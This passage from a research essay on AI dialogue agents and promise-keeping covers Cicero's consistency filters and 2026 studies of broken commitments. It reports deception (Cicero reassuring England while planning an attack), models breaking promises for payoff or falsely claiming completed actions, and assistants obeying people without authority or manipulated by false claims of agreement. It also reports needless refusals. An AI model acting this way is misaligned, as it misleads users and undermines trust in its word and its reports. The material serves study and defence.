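Only 13 of the 251 blocked messages, about 5%, contradicted the plan. Contradictions were rare to begin with, so the 24% of consistent messages that the filter blocked far outnumbered the 65% of contradictory ones. The filter was still useful because it cut the contradiction rate from 2.0% of all messages to 0.9% of those that passed. Cicero sends 128 messages in an average game, so this would reduce contradictions from about 2.5 to 1.2 per game if no other filter caught any.

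The main paper gives the 24% as a share of all messages, while the supplement gives it as a share of those that didn't contradict the plan. If the main paper is right, the filter blocked 243 messages instead of 251, and the contradiction rate among those that passed is still 0.9%. The small number of contradictions matters more, because with only 20 examples the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, which would leave between 1.5% and 0.5% of sent messages in conflict with the plan.

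The 18 harmless messages blocked for each real contradiction may have had little value. A Diplomacy expert reviewed messages from five games that the agent played against itself. Most of the blocked messages weren't clear contradictions, but the expert considered them either bad or "generic waffle", and found no blocked contradiction that would have helped the agent. In live games, this filter blocked 18.8% of generated messages.

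### Estimating what a message will cost

A message can be a mistake because it matches Cicero's plan, as when Cicero tells Russia which Russian territory it plans to attack. Cicero uses a value-based filter to handle such leaks.

Cicero writes eight candidate messages. It adds each one in turn to the conversation and uses the imitation model to predict the recipient's next move. piKL adjusts that prediction for the recipient's own interests. The value of the message is the score Cicero can expect from its planned move if the recipient moves as predicted. The calculation assumes that the recipient knows only what the message reveals about Cicero's plan.

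Suppose England's attack on a Russian centre gains 3 percentage points of the score if Russia doesn't defend the centre and loses 1 if it does. If Russia has a 20% chance of defending after a harmless message, the attack gains 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 points on average. A message that mentions the target might raise that chance to 70%, reducing the average gain to 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 points.

The filter acts only if the values of the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.7 points, or by a factor of 1.1. The builders chose these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. Cicero then discards the three candidates with the lowest values and chooses at random from the other five. The builders preferred this to always sending the best candidate because it prevented the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Always sending the best would also have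 favoured messages whose value Cicero had overestimated.

In a test on 127 situations, experts compared messages that the filter accepted with messages that it rejected. When they had a preference, they preferred the accepted message 62% of the time, so the filter had discarded the message they liked more in the other 38%.

The planning step reduces the causal confusion that made false thanks effective. A model trained to predict the final score directly from a message might predict a higher score simply because the wording is friendly. In Cicero's filter, a message affects the estimate only by changing what the recipient is likely to do. If England asks Russia to abandon a centre for nothing, the imitation model may predict that Russia will agree, but piKL lowers that probability because the move would hurt Russia. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as only a partial solution.

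The value calculation does not reward honesty, so a false promise of peace would score well if it made Russia less likely to defend. The correspondence filter works against such a promise, because offering peace also makes the planned attack look less likely. Together, the two filters should therefore favour messages that neither announce nor deny an attack, like England's question to Russia about Norway, which left out the move to the Barents Sea.

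### What the filters leave open

These filters all check messages that Cicero is about to send, and none checks whether an incoming message is true. So if Russia's false thanks lead the planner to choose Belgium, England's message announcing that move passes the filters.

The filters also do nothing about a promise that Cicero has already sent. Suppose Cicero, playing England, promises France support, and its planner then chooses a different move. The correspondence filter compares new messages with the new plan, so it will probably stop Cicero from repeating the promise, but it doesn't make Cicero withdraw it or give the support. Promises about later turns can also get through, because the filter checks messages only against the sender's orders for the current turn.

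The models that check messages also have weaknesses, because they learned from the same human games. The nonsense classifiers learned to accept whatever people wrote, including convincing lies. The correspondence filter uses a model whose predictions depend on the conversation, much as the imitation policy's do, so an opponent can influence it. After Russia's false thanks, the imitation policy gave at most 15% to all of England's moves other than Belgium. If the filter's model reacts in the same way, a reply that accepts the thanks can lower the probability of Norway by at most 15 points, compared with up to 94 before the thanks. If the filter measures the plain difference in probability, its margin is half a percentage point, so it can never block a message about a plan whose probability is already below that, and surprise betrayals are the plans most likely to fall into this range.

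Even when Cicero says something inconsistent in plain words, the filters may miss it. All of the filters were running when Cicero asked Italy to move into Venice and later objected to the move.

The published games can't show how much the filters help Cicero keep its promises. Turning off the nonsense filters didn't lower its score against imitation agents, which responded mostly to the number of messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report scores for those games, but not how many promises Cicero broke. A direct test would replay the same positions with and without the correspondence filter and count the promises each version breaks.

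### Detecting contradictions between sentences

Researchers working on ordinary conversation have tried to compare an agent's messages with each other. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) treated this as natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used conversations in which each speaker had a persona, a short list of facts such as "I have a pet dog". Annotators reduced each fact to a simple form (I, have pet, dog), which the researchers used to build about 310,000 labelled sentence pairs for training.

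Their definition of a contradiction is broader than the logical one. It includes any two statements the same person is unlikely to make, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor", although some people are both.

At each turn, a dialogue model scores a set of candidate replies, and the contradiction model checks each reply against the persona. The new score of a reply is

s − λ(s₁ − sₖ)c,

where s is its old score, c is the contradiction model's confidence that it contradicts the persona (zero if the model finds no contradiction), and s₁ and sₖ are the scores of the best and k-th best replies. With λ = 1, a top reply that certainly contradicts the persona drops to k-th place. If s₁ is 5 and sₖ is 2, a top reply with a confidence of 0.9 falls from 5 to 5 − 3 × 0.9 = 2.3.

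Welleck and colleagues tested this on turns where contradictions were especially likely. Each turn had 31 candidate replies, ten of which contradicted the persona. Reordering the candidates lowered the share of turns in which the top reply contradicted the persona from 32.5% to 9.0% for statements about what a person has, and from 17.6% to 4.1% for statements about what a person likes. The drop was smaller for personal attributes, from 8.0% to 5.7%. The top reply also matched the real human reply more often, so the method wasn't just choosing safe but irrelevant sentences.

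A contradiction model may not work on a kind of text it wasn't trained on. One design reached 90% accuracy on a checked set of the persona pairs when trained on similar pairs, but only 47% when trained on an older dataset built from image captions. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 35%. Cicero's builders avoided this problem by training on corrupted Diplomacy messages.

Persona facts are fixed in advance, but most of what an agent must stay consistent with comes up during the conversation. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) presents 17,713 conversations that end with a speaker contradicting something they said earlier, and compares two ways of finding the contradiction. A model can read the whole conversation at once, or it can compare the newest message with each earlier message by the same speaker and keep the highest probability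 of a contradiction. Comparing pairs worked better on conversations between people and chatbots, which differed from the training data.

This method uses only one speaker's messages, so it can miss a meaning that depends on what the other speaker said. If France writes "Can you support me into Belgium?" and England answers "Sure", England has made a promise, but "Sure" on its own doesn't contradict anything England might say later. Many agreements in negotiation take this form, so this weakness would matter a great deal in Diplomacy.

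False alarms are another problem in long conversations. If each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a message has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged after 20 earlier messages and a 63% chance after 100. Tests can understate the share of alarms that are false if contradictions are more common in the test set than in real conversations. Half of the 764 conversations with chatbots in Nie and colleagues' set end in a contradiction. If a detector catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of other messages, 90% of its alarms on such a set would be correct. If only 2% of messages were contradictions, as in the sample from Cicero's games, about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

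Sometimes an honest negotiator should contradict what it said before. If England can no longer give France the support it promised, it should say, "I'm sorry, I can't help you into Belgium after all." A filter that rejects every contradiction would block this message, and France would attack without knowing that the support wasn't coming. Cicero's correspondence filter lets the apology through because it compares the message with England's current plan.

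### Training a model to avoid contradictions

A filter discards bad messages but doesn't make the dialogue model less likely to write them. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) trains the model itself to give such messages a low probability. Ordinary training adds −log p to the loss for a token with probability p. For tokens in examples labelled as bad, unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − p) instead. A bad token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01.

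The paper reports that this made models repeat themselves less and use rare words more often, and made their replies measurably more coherent when the bad examples were contradictions. Nie and colleagues object that the work on contradictions measured only perplexity, not how often the trained models contradicted themselves when they wrote freely. A model can learn to give the labelled contradictions a low probability and still produce new ones.

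*Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) combined training with a filter. Its agent tries to persuade people to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. During the conversation, a program records up to five facts about each side in a profile, such as whether the user wants to donate. A candidate reply is inconsistent if it implies something different from the profile.

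In one of their examples, the user has declined to donate, and the language model proposes a reply that falsely claims agreement, "Thanks for your donation". The profile records that the user doesn't want to donate, so the filter removes the reply. An agent that applied the same comparison to incoming messages could in principle reject Russia's thanks to England, if it had an accurate record of what it had agreed to. But accuracy would be a problem, because the classifiers that filled in Shi and colleagues' profiles scored 0.66 for the agent's messages and 0.62 for the user's, where 1 is perfect. If a classifier missed a refusal, the profile would contain nothing that contradicts the thanks.

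About 6.6% of candidate replies were inconsistent and 9.0% were repetitive. After filtering, a second model chose among the remaining replies. It had learned from one expert, who spent three hours marking acceptable replies in ten conversations. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to refine the language model, with the highest reward for the reply a person had really written, a lower one for replies that used a persuasion strategy, and the lowest for repetitive or inconsistent replies. Fifty people talked to each version and rated its consistency from 1 to 5:

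| Version | Consistency | Average donation | Share who donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 3.95 | $0.33 | 50% |
| With the filter | 3.84 | $0.38 | 57% |
| With the filter and the model that chose replies | 3.98 | $0.62 | 72% |
| With both and reinforcement learning | 4.17 | $0.53 | 61% |

The filter alone didn't raise the consistency rating. Shi and colleagues suggest that it did little because the agent still picked at random among the replies that passed. This explanation fits the donation results better than the consistency ratings. Another likely reason is that the filter could detect contradictions about only five facts, while users judged the whole conversation. Reinforcement learning gave the best consistency rating, but no rating differed from the original model's by a statistically significant amount.

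Their training also closed only part of the distribution gap. After scoring the model's candidate replies for one turn, the program continued the conversation with the human reply, so the model never had to recover from its own mistakes.

### Filtering the training dialogues

Builders can also filter before training, by choosing which conversations a model learns from. Cicero's builders, for example, removed suspected lies from the intent model's training data. This filtering doesn't block messages during play, so it can't stop any bad ones the model still writes.

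Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk*, filtered conversations that language models had written themselves. One model played a client and another played an agent, such as a shopkeeper or a doctor, with instructions to work through a fixed series of questions. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations, kept some of them, and trained the agent further on those. They then had the new agent hold 100 conversations and counted how many steps of the series it completed:

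| Conversations kept for training | Average steps completed | Conversations that reached an ending |
|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 2.15 | 26% |
| All | 2.22 | 29% |
| A random 10% | 2.15 | 24% |
| At least five steps completed | 2.41 | 32% |
| The best 5% by share of steps completed | 2.54 | 36% |
| The best 1% by share of steps completed | 2.31 | 29% |

Training on the best 5%, about 450 conversations, worked better than training on all 9,000. Training on only the best 1%, about 90 conversations, lost much of that gain. Nine people judged 20 conversations from each of five versions and rated the agent trained on the best 5% significantly higher than the others on all but one question. Keeping conversations with at least five completed steps had improved the automatic count, but the judges didn't confirm that improvement, so the count had measured something they didn't value.

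Even the better agents sometimes ignored their instructions after the first question, or kept looping back to it. In tentative trials, repeating the whole cycle brought small gains at first but became unstable when too few conversations passed the filter.

The results show that a model can learn to follow a plan more closely from carefully chosen examples. Whether it learns to keep its promises depends on what the filter selects, and a filter applied only to the conversation can't compare promises with later actions.

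### Consistency work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the datasets from 2018 and 2020. *MoCoRP* (2025), which models the relation between a persona and a reply, describes a line of work that mostly aims to keep an agent true to its persona. One system applies unlikelihood training with inference data from outside dialogue. Another stores what it learned about implication and about the flow of conversation in separate memories. A third selects the persona facts relevant to a reply, then refines the reply. All of these help an agent avoid saying that it has no pets after mentioning its dog. A promise to support France is harder to handle because the agent breaks it by giving an order, which may not contradict anything said in the conversation.

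Some recent work rewards or checks more than single replies. Gul and colleagues rewarded their simulated users over whole conversations, but these rewards test whether a simulator stays on its task, not whether it does what it said it would do. Kong and colleagues' trade simulation comes closer to protecting an agent's commitments because it includes a check before signing. A false claim that the agent had already accepted a tariff would have to pass this check before the claim could bind the agent. Such a check is possible because a trade deal has explicit terms and a moment of signing, whereas a Diplomacy player can make a promise just by replying "sure".

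## Whether planners and newer language models keep their word

### Cicero among people

Cicero combined planning, intents and filters in its 40 league games in 2022, and its average score was more than twice that of its human opponents. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

These results show that Cicero negotiated well enough to win, but they don't show that it kept its word. A Diplomacy player can win by keeping promises or by breaking them at the right moment, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how many promises Cicero broke in the league.

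Cicero replanned after every message, so a promise that was honest when sent could be false by the deadline. A game with the average 292 messages and 16 rounds of moves would involve about 18 new plans per round. If Cicero promises another player support halfway through a round, and each of the nine later plans has an independent 2% chance of dropping the promised order, the promise will fail about 17% of the time.

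### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disagree. Their survey *AI Deception* presents Cicero as a system that learned to deceive people. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so a system can deceive without intending to. In one example, Cicero plays France and agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then tells England that it will defend England there, and once England is convinced, it tells Germany that they are ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany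 before it reassured England.

Cicero's design suggests how this could happen without a plan to lie. The dialogue model learned from people, who often make offers such as promising to defend England if someone invades. The planner chooses moves only for the current turn, and such an offer may not concern any of them, so the filter that compares messages with planned orders could easily let it through. The value-based filter might even favour the offer, because England is less likely to guard against a friend. Cicero would then send a false reassurance partly because of its effect on England, although no component had represented it as a lie.

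This is deception by Park and colleagues' definition if it happens systematically. It probably isn't by the definition Peskov and colleagues gave their players, which requires a liar to know the statement is false. "Largely honest" describes how often Cicero told the truth, so neither a few striking examples of deception nor the builders' intention to make Cicero honest can settle whether the description is accurate.

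Cicero's records could settle part of the dispute. For each broken promise, a researcher could compare the promised order with Cicero's intent when it wrote the message, to see whether the promise was already false or Cicero changed its plan later. Until someone publishes a count of each, Cicero's design supports treating its statements about its current moves as a fair account of its plan at that moment, but not as a reliable forecast of its orders.

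### Broken promises in 24 later games

Wongkamjan and colleagues provide the best available figures on Cicero's promises. In their 24 games, people filled 69 of the seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Cicero won 20 of the games. The table shows how often the researchers' parser flagged a broken promise, and how often a player adopted a move that another player had suggested and that wasn't in their original plan:

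| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken promises | Suggestions adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other. But Cicero also wrote more, averaging 205 messages per game compared with 107 for a person. Counting all recipients, the parser flagged a similar number of broken promises per game for each copy of Cicero (about 1.3) and each person (about 1.4).

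Only about half of the flagged breaches were real, and the parser missed promises that didn't name a specific move. It would probably not have counted an offer to defend an ally against any invader, so these figures don't resolve Park and colleagues' main complaint.

The last column is relevant to manipulation. People persuaded Cicero with 8.6% of their suggestions, compared with 21.1% of their suggestions to each other. We would expect this from a planner that checks each proposal against its own interests. The difference is weaker evidence about false claims of agreement, because these were ordinary suggestions and Cicero may have rejected good ones as well as bad ones.

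People nevertheless distrusted Cicero. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They suspected 1,005 lies from Cicero, while the parser flagged 53 broken promises. The players knew that a program was taking part, and their average score for identifying it rose from 0.58 after the first round of moves to 0.81 at the end of the game, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the suspicion may therefore have been distrust of a program. Contradictions like Cicero's two messages about Venice could also have made honest statements look like lies.

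### Making a broken promise costly

People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because they believed Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) replaced free conversation with formal agreements about which moves two players would make. Programs that could make these agreements played better than programs that couldn't. A program that made agreements and then broke them could take advantage of partners that kept theirs, but this advantage shrank greatly when the other programs punished any program that broke an agreement.

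Punishment of this kind would do little to deter Cicero, because its estimates of future scores take no account of what it has promised.

The victim must also recognise a breach to punish it. Formal agreements name exact moves, so a program can compare them with the orders. This comparison is harder when the agreement is an informal reply such as "sure".

### Promises without the means to keep them

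Recent research on promises has extended from Diplomacy to general-purpose language models. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that a chatbot cannot keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from one that runs only when the user writes to it.

Researchers collected 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other actions to be done later. They tested four models that anyone can download and run, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest setup, the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again.

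In that setup, 45.9% of replies failed. Most failures (37.2% of all replies) were empty promises, and the rest (8.7%) falsely claimed that the model had already done something, such as setting a reminder. The failure rate ranged from 35% for Qwen3.5 9B to 60% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more capable model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of replies and usually told the user that it couldn't do what they had asked. It was also the judge in the study, so it assessed its own replies.

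The exact rates are uncertain because the automatic checker flagged some replies that human annotators considered acceptable. Counting all such disagreements in the models' favour would lower the 45.9% rate to 31.5%. The rate also depends on what users ask for. Across two versions of the chatbot without tools, the failure rate was 51.7% on requests built from the researchers' templates but 26.2% on requests taken from recorded voice commands.

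Adding a tool that could schedule reminders lowered the failure rate to 14.8%. Some models still promised a reminder without calling the tool. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed a call, excluding replies that asked the user for missing details. The model could have kept these promises, but its action didn't match its words, as when an imitation agent promises support and then orders something else.

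Tang and colleagues compared three remedies. One told the model plainly what it could do between messages. Another also gave it rules, such as never promising a later action without scheduling it. The third used the checker to find faulty replies and asked the model to rewrite them. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed, and how much more often models with a scheduler refused requests they could have fulfilled:

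| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Increase in needless refusals with a scheduler (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 14.8 | – |
| Facts about what it can do | 25.0 | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| Facts and rules | 5.3 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Rewriting looks best, but the same checker selected the replies to rewrite and scored the results, so any failures it tends to miss don't appear in the table. Rewriting also removes a promise instead of making the model keep it, so a user who asks for a reminder still doesn't get one, but at least knows to set one.

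Imitation is a plausible source of empty promises, since a model can copy "I'll remind you tomorrow" as easily as a claim about a time zone. But in the setup without tools, telling the models what they could do removed almost half of the failures. This suggests that the models could already decline, and that part of the problem was missing information about their abilities.

### Agreements lost before the decision

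A model may also agree to something it can easily do and then do something else. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents drawn from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The two agents bought resources from a shared supply to complete private projects. In each round, each agent could send up to five messages before they placed their orders independently. If their combined order for any resource exceeded the supply, both scored zero.

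Suppose six units of stone are available, and the agents agree that the first will order four and the second two. If the second agent then orders three, the total is seven, and both lose the whole round.

The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each. A language model that read the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of the 2,880 rounds. Orders exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds, and 41.7% of those rounds contained an abandoned agreement. These figures imply that the rate in the remaining rounds was about 12.5% and that most abandoned agreements didn't make the agents lose the round.

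Some rounds may have had no agreement to abandon, so at least 17.1% of agreements failed. The labels are also imprecise, as the model matched people's labels only moderately well on the 40 rounds that both labelled.

The agents' private notes help to explain the failures. In some cases, an agent proposed a division and then worked out its order from scratch, without mentioning the proposal in its notes. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia", and it resembles the imitation agent's incoherent promises. In other cases, an agent proposed a plan, its partner accepted, and the agent then switched to an order that would earn it more, which looks like a strategic breach. Yao and colleagues don't report how common each pattern was, and they leave it to future work to separate coordination failures from rational betrayal.

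Showing the agents each other's projects before they talked did little to help them keep their agreements. In 120 further games with this information, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini abandoned agreements in 13.8% of rounds, down from 14.8%.

Conversation was still very useful, even with a partner that sometimes broke its word. When the agents' interests conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18.0% for pairs that couldn't.

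### Promises broken for a better payoff

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether models break promises when they know exactly what they would gain. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and six simple games with three to five players. They instructed each model to maximise its own payout, told it what it and the other players had publicly announced, and then asked it to choose its action in private.

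In one game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put in a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. Suppose an agent in a group of five has announced that it will contribute all its tokens. If it contributes none instead, it keeps five tokens and loses 1.5 from its share of the pool, so it gains 3.5. The other four players lose 1.5 each, and the group loses 2.5 overall.

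Other broken promises in the study did no harm. In another game, a volunteer earns nothing and everyone else earns a dollar, as long as at least one person volunteers. If two players have said they will volunteer, one of them can withdraw and gain a dollar without reducing what anyone else earns. The researchers still count this as a broken promise.

The models broke their announced promises in 56.6% of cases on average. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, 68.2%. The researchers also measured how often models broke a promise with each kind of effect when such a breach was possible:

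| Effect of breaking the promise | Average rate when possible |
|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group does not lose | 72.9% |
| The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The agent does not gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

The models broke promises most often when they stood to gain, which suggests they did so strategically. But the comparison isn't exact, because different games offered different opportunities. The models were also told to maximise their payout, so the result is weaker evidence of how they behave without that goal.

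The 56.6% is also less dramatic when compared with the 66.7% expected from an agent that ignores its own announcements. If all announcements are equally common, such an agent would contradict its announcement half the time in a game with two options and five-sixths of the time in a game with six, and the study used three games of each type. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size, as if it had ignored what it was supposed to have said. Most of the other models had lower rates, so the announcements had some influence on them.

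The models' explanations fit this reading. GPT-5.1 read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of having broken a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that these models usually pursued the payoff without considering the promise. But the researchers had asked for only brief reasoning, so a model might have considered the promise without mentioning it.

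An apology may be no better a guide to what a model will do next. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They told pairs of identical models how the previous round had ended, let them apologise, and then asked them to choose again. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, but then kept betraying the partner even when the partner cooperated.

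When the models could attach compensation to an apology for a betrayal, both players cooperated after compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not after those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Even an apology with compensation was therefore not a reliable sign of cooperation. An apology is a commitment only if it specifies what the speaker will do, so not all of these mismatches are broken promises.

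### Who can talk a model out of a promise

The studies so far test whether an agent breaks its promises on its own. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), other people tried to cancel or revive the agent's promises, which makes it the closest of the 2026 studies to the test with Russia's false thanks.

In a shared work chat, Alice asks an assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. The researchers wrote this promise themselves and kept it the same in every condition. Later, someone says the booking is no longer needed. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the company's policy authorises may release the assistant from its promise. The researchers call this right "standing". Alice's colleague Bob doesn't have it, and neither does her manager unless the policy grants it.

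Wei and colleagues built 1,440 episodes around eight kinds of promise and reported results on 1,080 of them. They tested six models. The table shows results (%) when the assistant had no written policy on who could cancel:

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Dropped it without asking after a message from someone without standing | Kept it after Alice directly cancelled it | Acted when Bob revived a promise Alice had cancelled |
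|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 18 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 19 | 39 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 61 | 39 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 64 | 0 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 58 | 8 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 28 | 0 | 8 |

The second column shows that models often failed to keep a promise even when nobody interfered. Part of this is due to one of the eight tasks, in which Alice asked for an announcement but didn't supply the text, and several models asked her for it instead of posting anything.

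Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often carried out a promise after Alice had released them from it. In the transcripts, the assistant acknowledges the cancellation and books the room a few messages later. Wei and colleagues describe this as losing track of whether the promise still stands. The assistant's acknowledgement was as weakly tied to what it later did as an imitation agent's promise is.

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of cancellations but obeyed too many people. When Bob directly told them not to book the room, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. Sol was more careful when Bob only hinted that the room was unnecessary, asking Alice in 92% of runs. This is why its overall rate in the third column is much lower than 83%.

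A one-paragraph policy greatly reduced this obedience in the two larger models. Under the policy, only the requester, or someone they named, could cancel a request, and the assistant had to check any other cancellation with the requester. The rate at which Qwen3.8-27B dropped promises without asking fell from 64% to 21% of cases, and Sol's fell from 28% to 1%. The policy hardly changed how often Qwen3.5-9B carried out cancelled promises.

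The last column of the table is the closest to Russia's trick. Alice has cancelled her request where the assistant can see it, but Bob says to go ahead with it after all. All the models except Sol followed Bob in at least two-thirds of runs, and most of them did so at once, before the agenda was final. They could have found reason to question Bob's message in the earlier conversation, just as England could have looked back and seen that it had never agreed to go to Belgium.

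One important difference is that Bob gives an instruction, whereas Russia made a false statement about England's past. Another part of the study used statements of fact. Bob or the manager reported that Alice had cancelled, which was true half the time. Without a policy, four of the six models checked with Alice in at most 10% of runs, while Qwen3.8-27B did so in 32% and Sol in 44%. Sol's checking depended strongly on rank, as it checked 89% of Bob's reports but none of the manager's.

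### Keeping a list of promises

Wei and colleagues also tested a ledger, in which the assistant keeps a running list of its promises, the people it made them to, and whether each one is still open. The assistant sees the ledger again after every message, so it doesn't have to work out the state of each promise from the whole conversation.

The list's contents matter a great deal. In an earlier test, the researchers supplied an accurate list that named the person owed each promise but didn't record cancellations. Gemma then carried out 74% of cancelled promises, up from 53%, presumably because the list still showed them as open. When the researchers added each promise's status to the list, the rate fell to 32%.

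The next table shows what happened (%) when five of the models kept their own ledgers. The first two columns count cancellations by Alice or someone she had named. Accuracy is the share of episodes in which the assistant did what the situation required:

| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise, no ledger | Same, with ledger | Recorded an invalid cancellation, ledger alone | Same, ledger and policy | Accuracy, policy alone | Accuracy, ledger and policy |
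|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 6 | 67 | 46 | 44 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 4 | 84 | 14 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24 | 85 | 68 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 0 | 77 | 1 | 63 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 49 | 83 |

In four of the five models, the ledger almost eliminated one error. Without the policy, it made another error worse, because the models recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel and then acted on those records. Gemma's rate of dropping promises without asking rose from 11% to 55%, after subtracting the rate at which it dropped them anyway. Every model was more accurate with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, but only Luna's improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain.

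This is a warning for anyone adding a ledger to a Diplomacy agent. If Russia thanks England for an agreement England never made, and England's program records it as real, the false claim stays in the agent's own record and can influence later turns too. To prevent this, the program would again have to accept only England's own words as proof that England had agreed.

Such a rule would be harder to apply in Diplomacy than in the work chat, where the researchers had already recorded the promise in the ledger. An opponent could exploit any doubt about whether "sounds good" was a promise and which proposal it referred to.

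### Repeating the false thanks

None of these 2026 studies tests how a model responds when another party thanks it for an agreement it never made. Wei and colleagues' work chat could easily be adapted to test this. A researcher could remove Alice's request and the assistant's promise, then have Bob write, "Thanks for agreeing to book Maple for Friday!" In control runs, Bob could either ask for the booking or not mention it. If the assistant booked the room more often after the false thanks than after the request, the claim of agreement would have had an effect beyond that of a request.

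Bob should claim that the assistant agreed to something it has a reason not to do, such as cancelling Alice's existing reservation. A helpful assistant might make a booking that nobody objects to even without that claim. In further runs, the assistant should refuse Bob before he thanks it for agreeing.

The study by Shi and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. The researchers wrote announcements and told each model that it had made them, so every promise in the study was in a sense a false claim about the model's past. A model as suggestible as Cicero's imitation policy would have gone along with most of these claims, but the models acted in line with them only 43% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had ignored them. Qwen3-30B acted in line with them 71% of the time, so it might be more vulnerable to false claims than the others.

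An opponent's message could still have a stronger effect than this result suggests. Shi and colleagues gave the models exact payoffs and told them to maximise their own, which made it easy to see how much they would lose by following the announcement. Such losses are much harder to see in a long negotiation. The result is also only partly reassuring, since a model that gives little weight to a false report of its promises may give just as little weight to its real ones.

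### Imitation or later training

The 2026 studies found many of the breaches that an imitation agent would produce, but imitation may not have caused them. These models were trained further after learning to predict human text, and either stage could have produced the behaviour.

An assistant that drops a promise to Alice because Bob tells it to may be copying human conversations in which colleagues usually pass on cancellations honestly. Or its later training may have taught it to do what the latest speaker asks, which would be closer to sycophancy. Wei and colleagues favour a comparison with sycophancy, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

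The results show that a model's training data can't be the whole explanation. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before acting, the rate at which it carried out cancelled promises fell from 67% to 33%. Gemma's rate fell from 53% to 9%. The models' parameters were the same in both conditions, so part of the failure came from how the researchers ran them. However, without a policy, reasoning also made the models more likely to drop promises on the word of people without standing.

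A more direct test would compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developers trained further. Kang and colleagues compared models this way to measure how well each version predicted human dialogue. To test promises, a researcher would give both versions the same conversation, with and without the false thanks, and measure the probability each assigns to the promised action.

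Suppose the base model's probability rises from 6% to 80%. If the trained version's probability rises as much, learning to predict text was enough to create the weakness, and later training failed to remove it. If the trained version's probability rises only to 10%, later training mostly removed the weakness. If instead the base model's probability barely changes while the trained version's rises to 80%, the weakness came from later training.

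The base model may do badly for reasons unrelated to promises, such as not understanding the task or failing to call the tool that books the room. The test should therefore use a simple choice between two actions and include conversations with no promise. It should also present each conversation both as a plain transcript, which suits the base model, and in the chat format that the trained version normally receives.

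Comparing two versions wouldn't fully settle whether imitation is responsible, because later training often begins by teaching the model to copy examples of good replies, which is also imitation. A version saved after that stage, but before any training on ratings or rewards, would show at which stage the behaviour changed.

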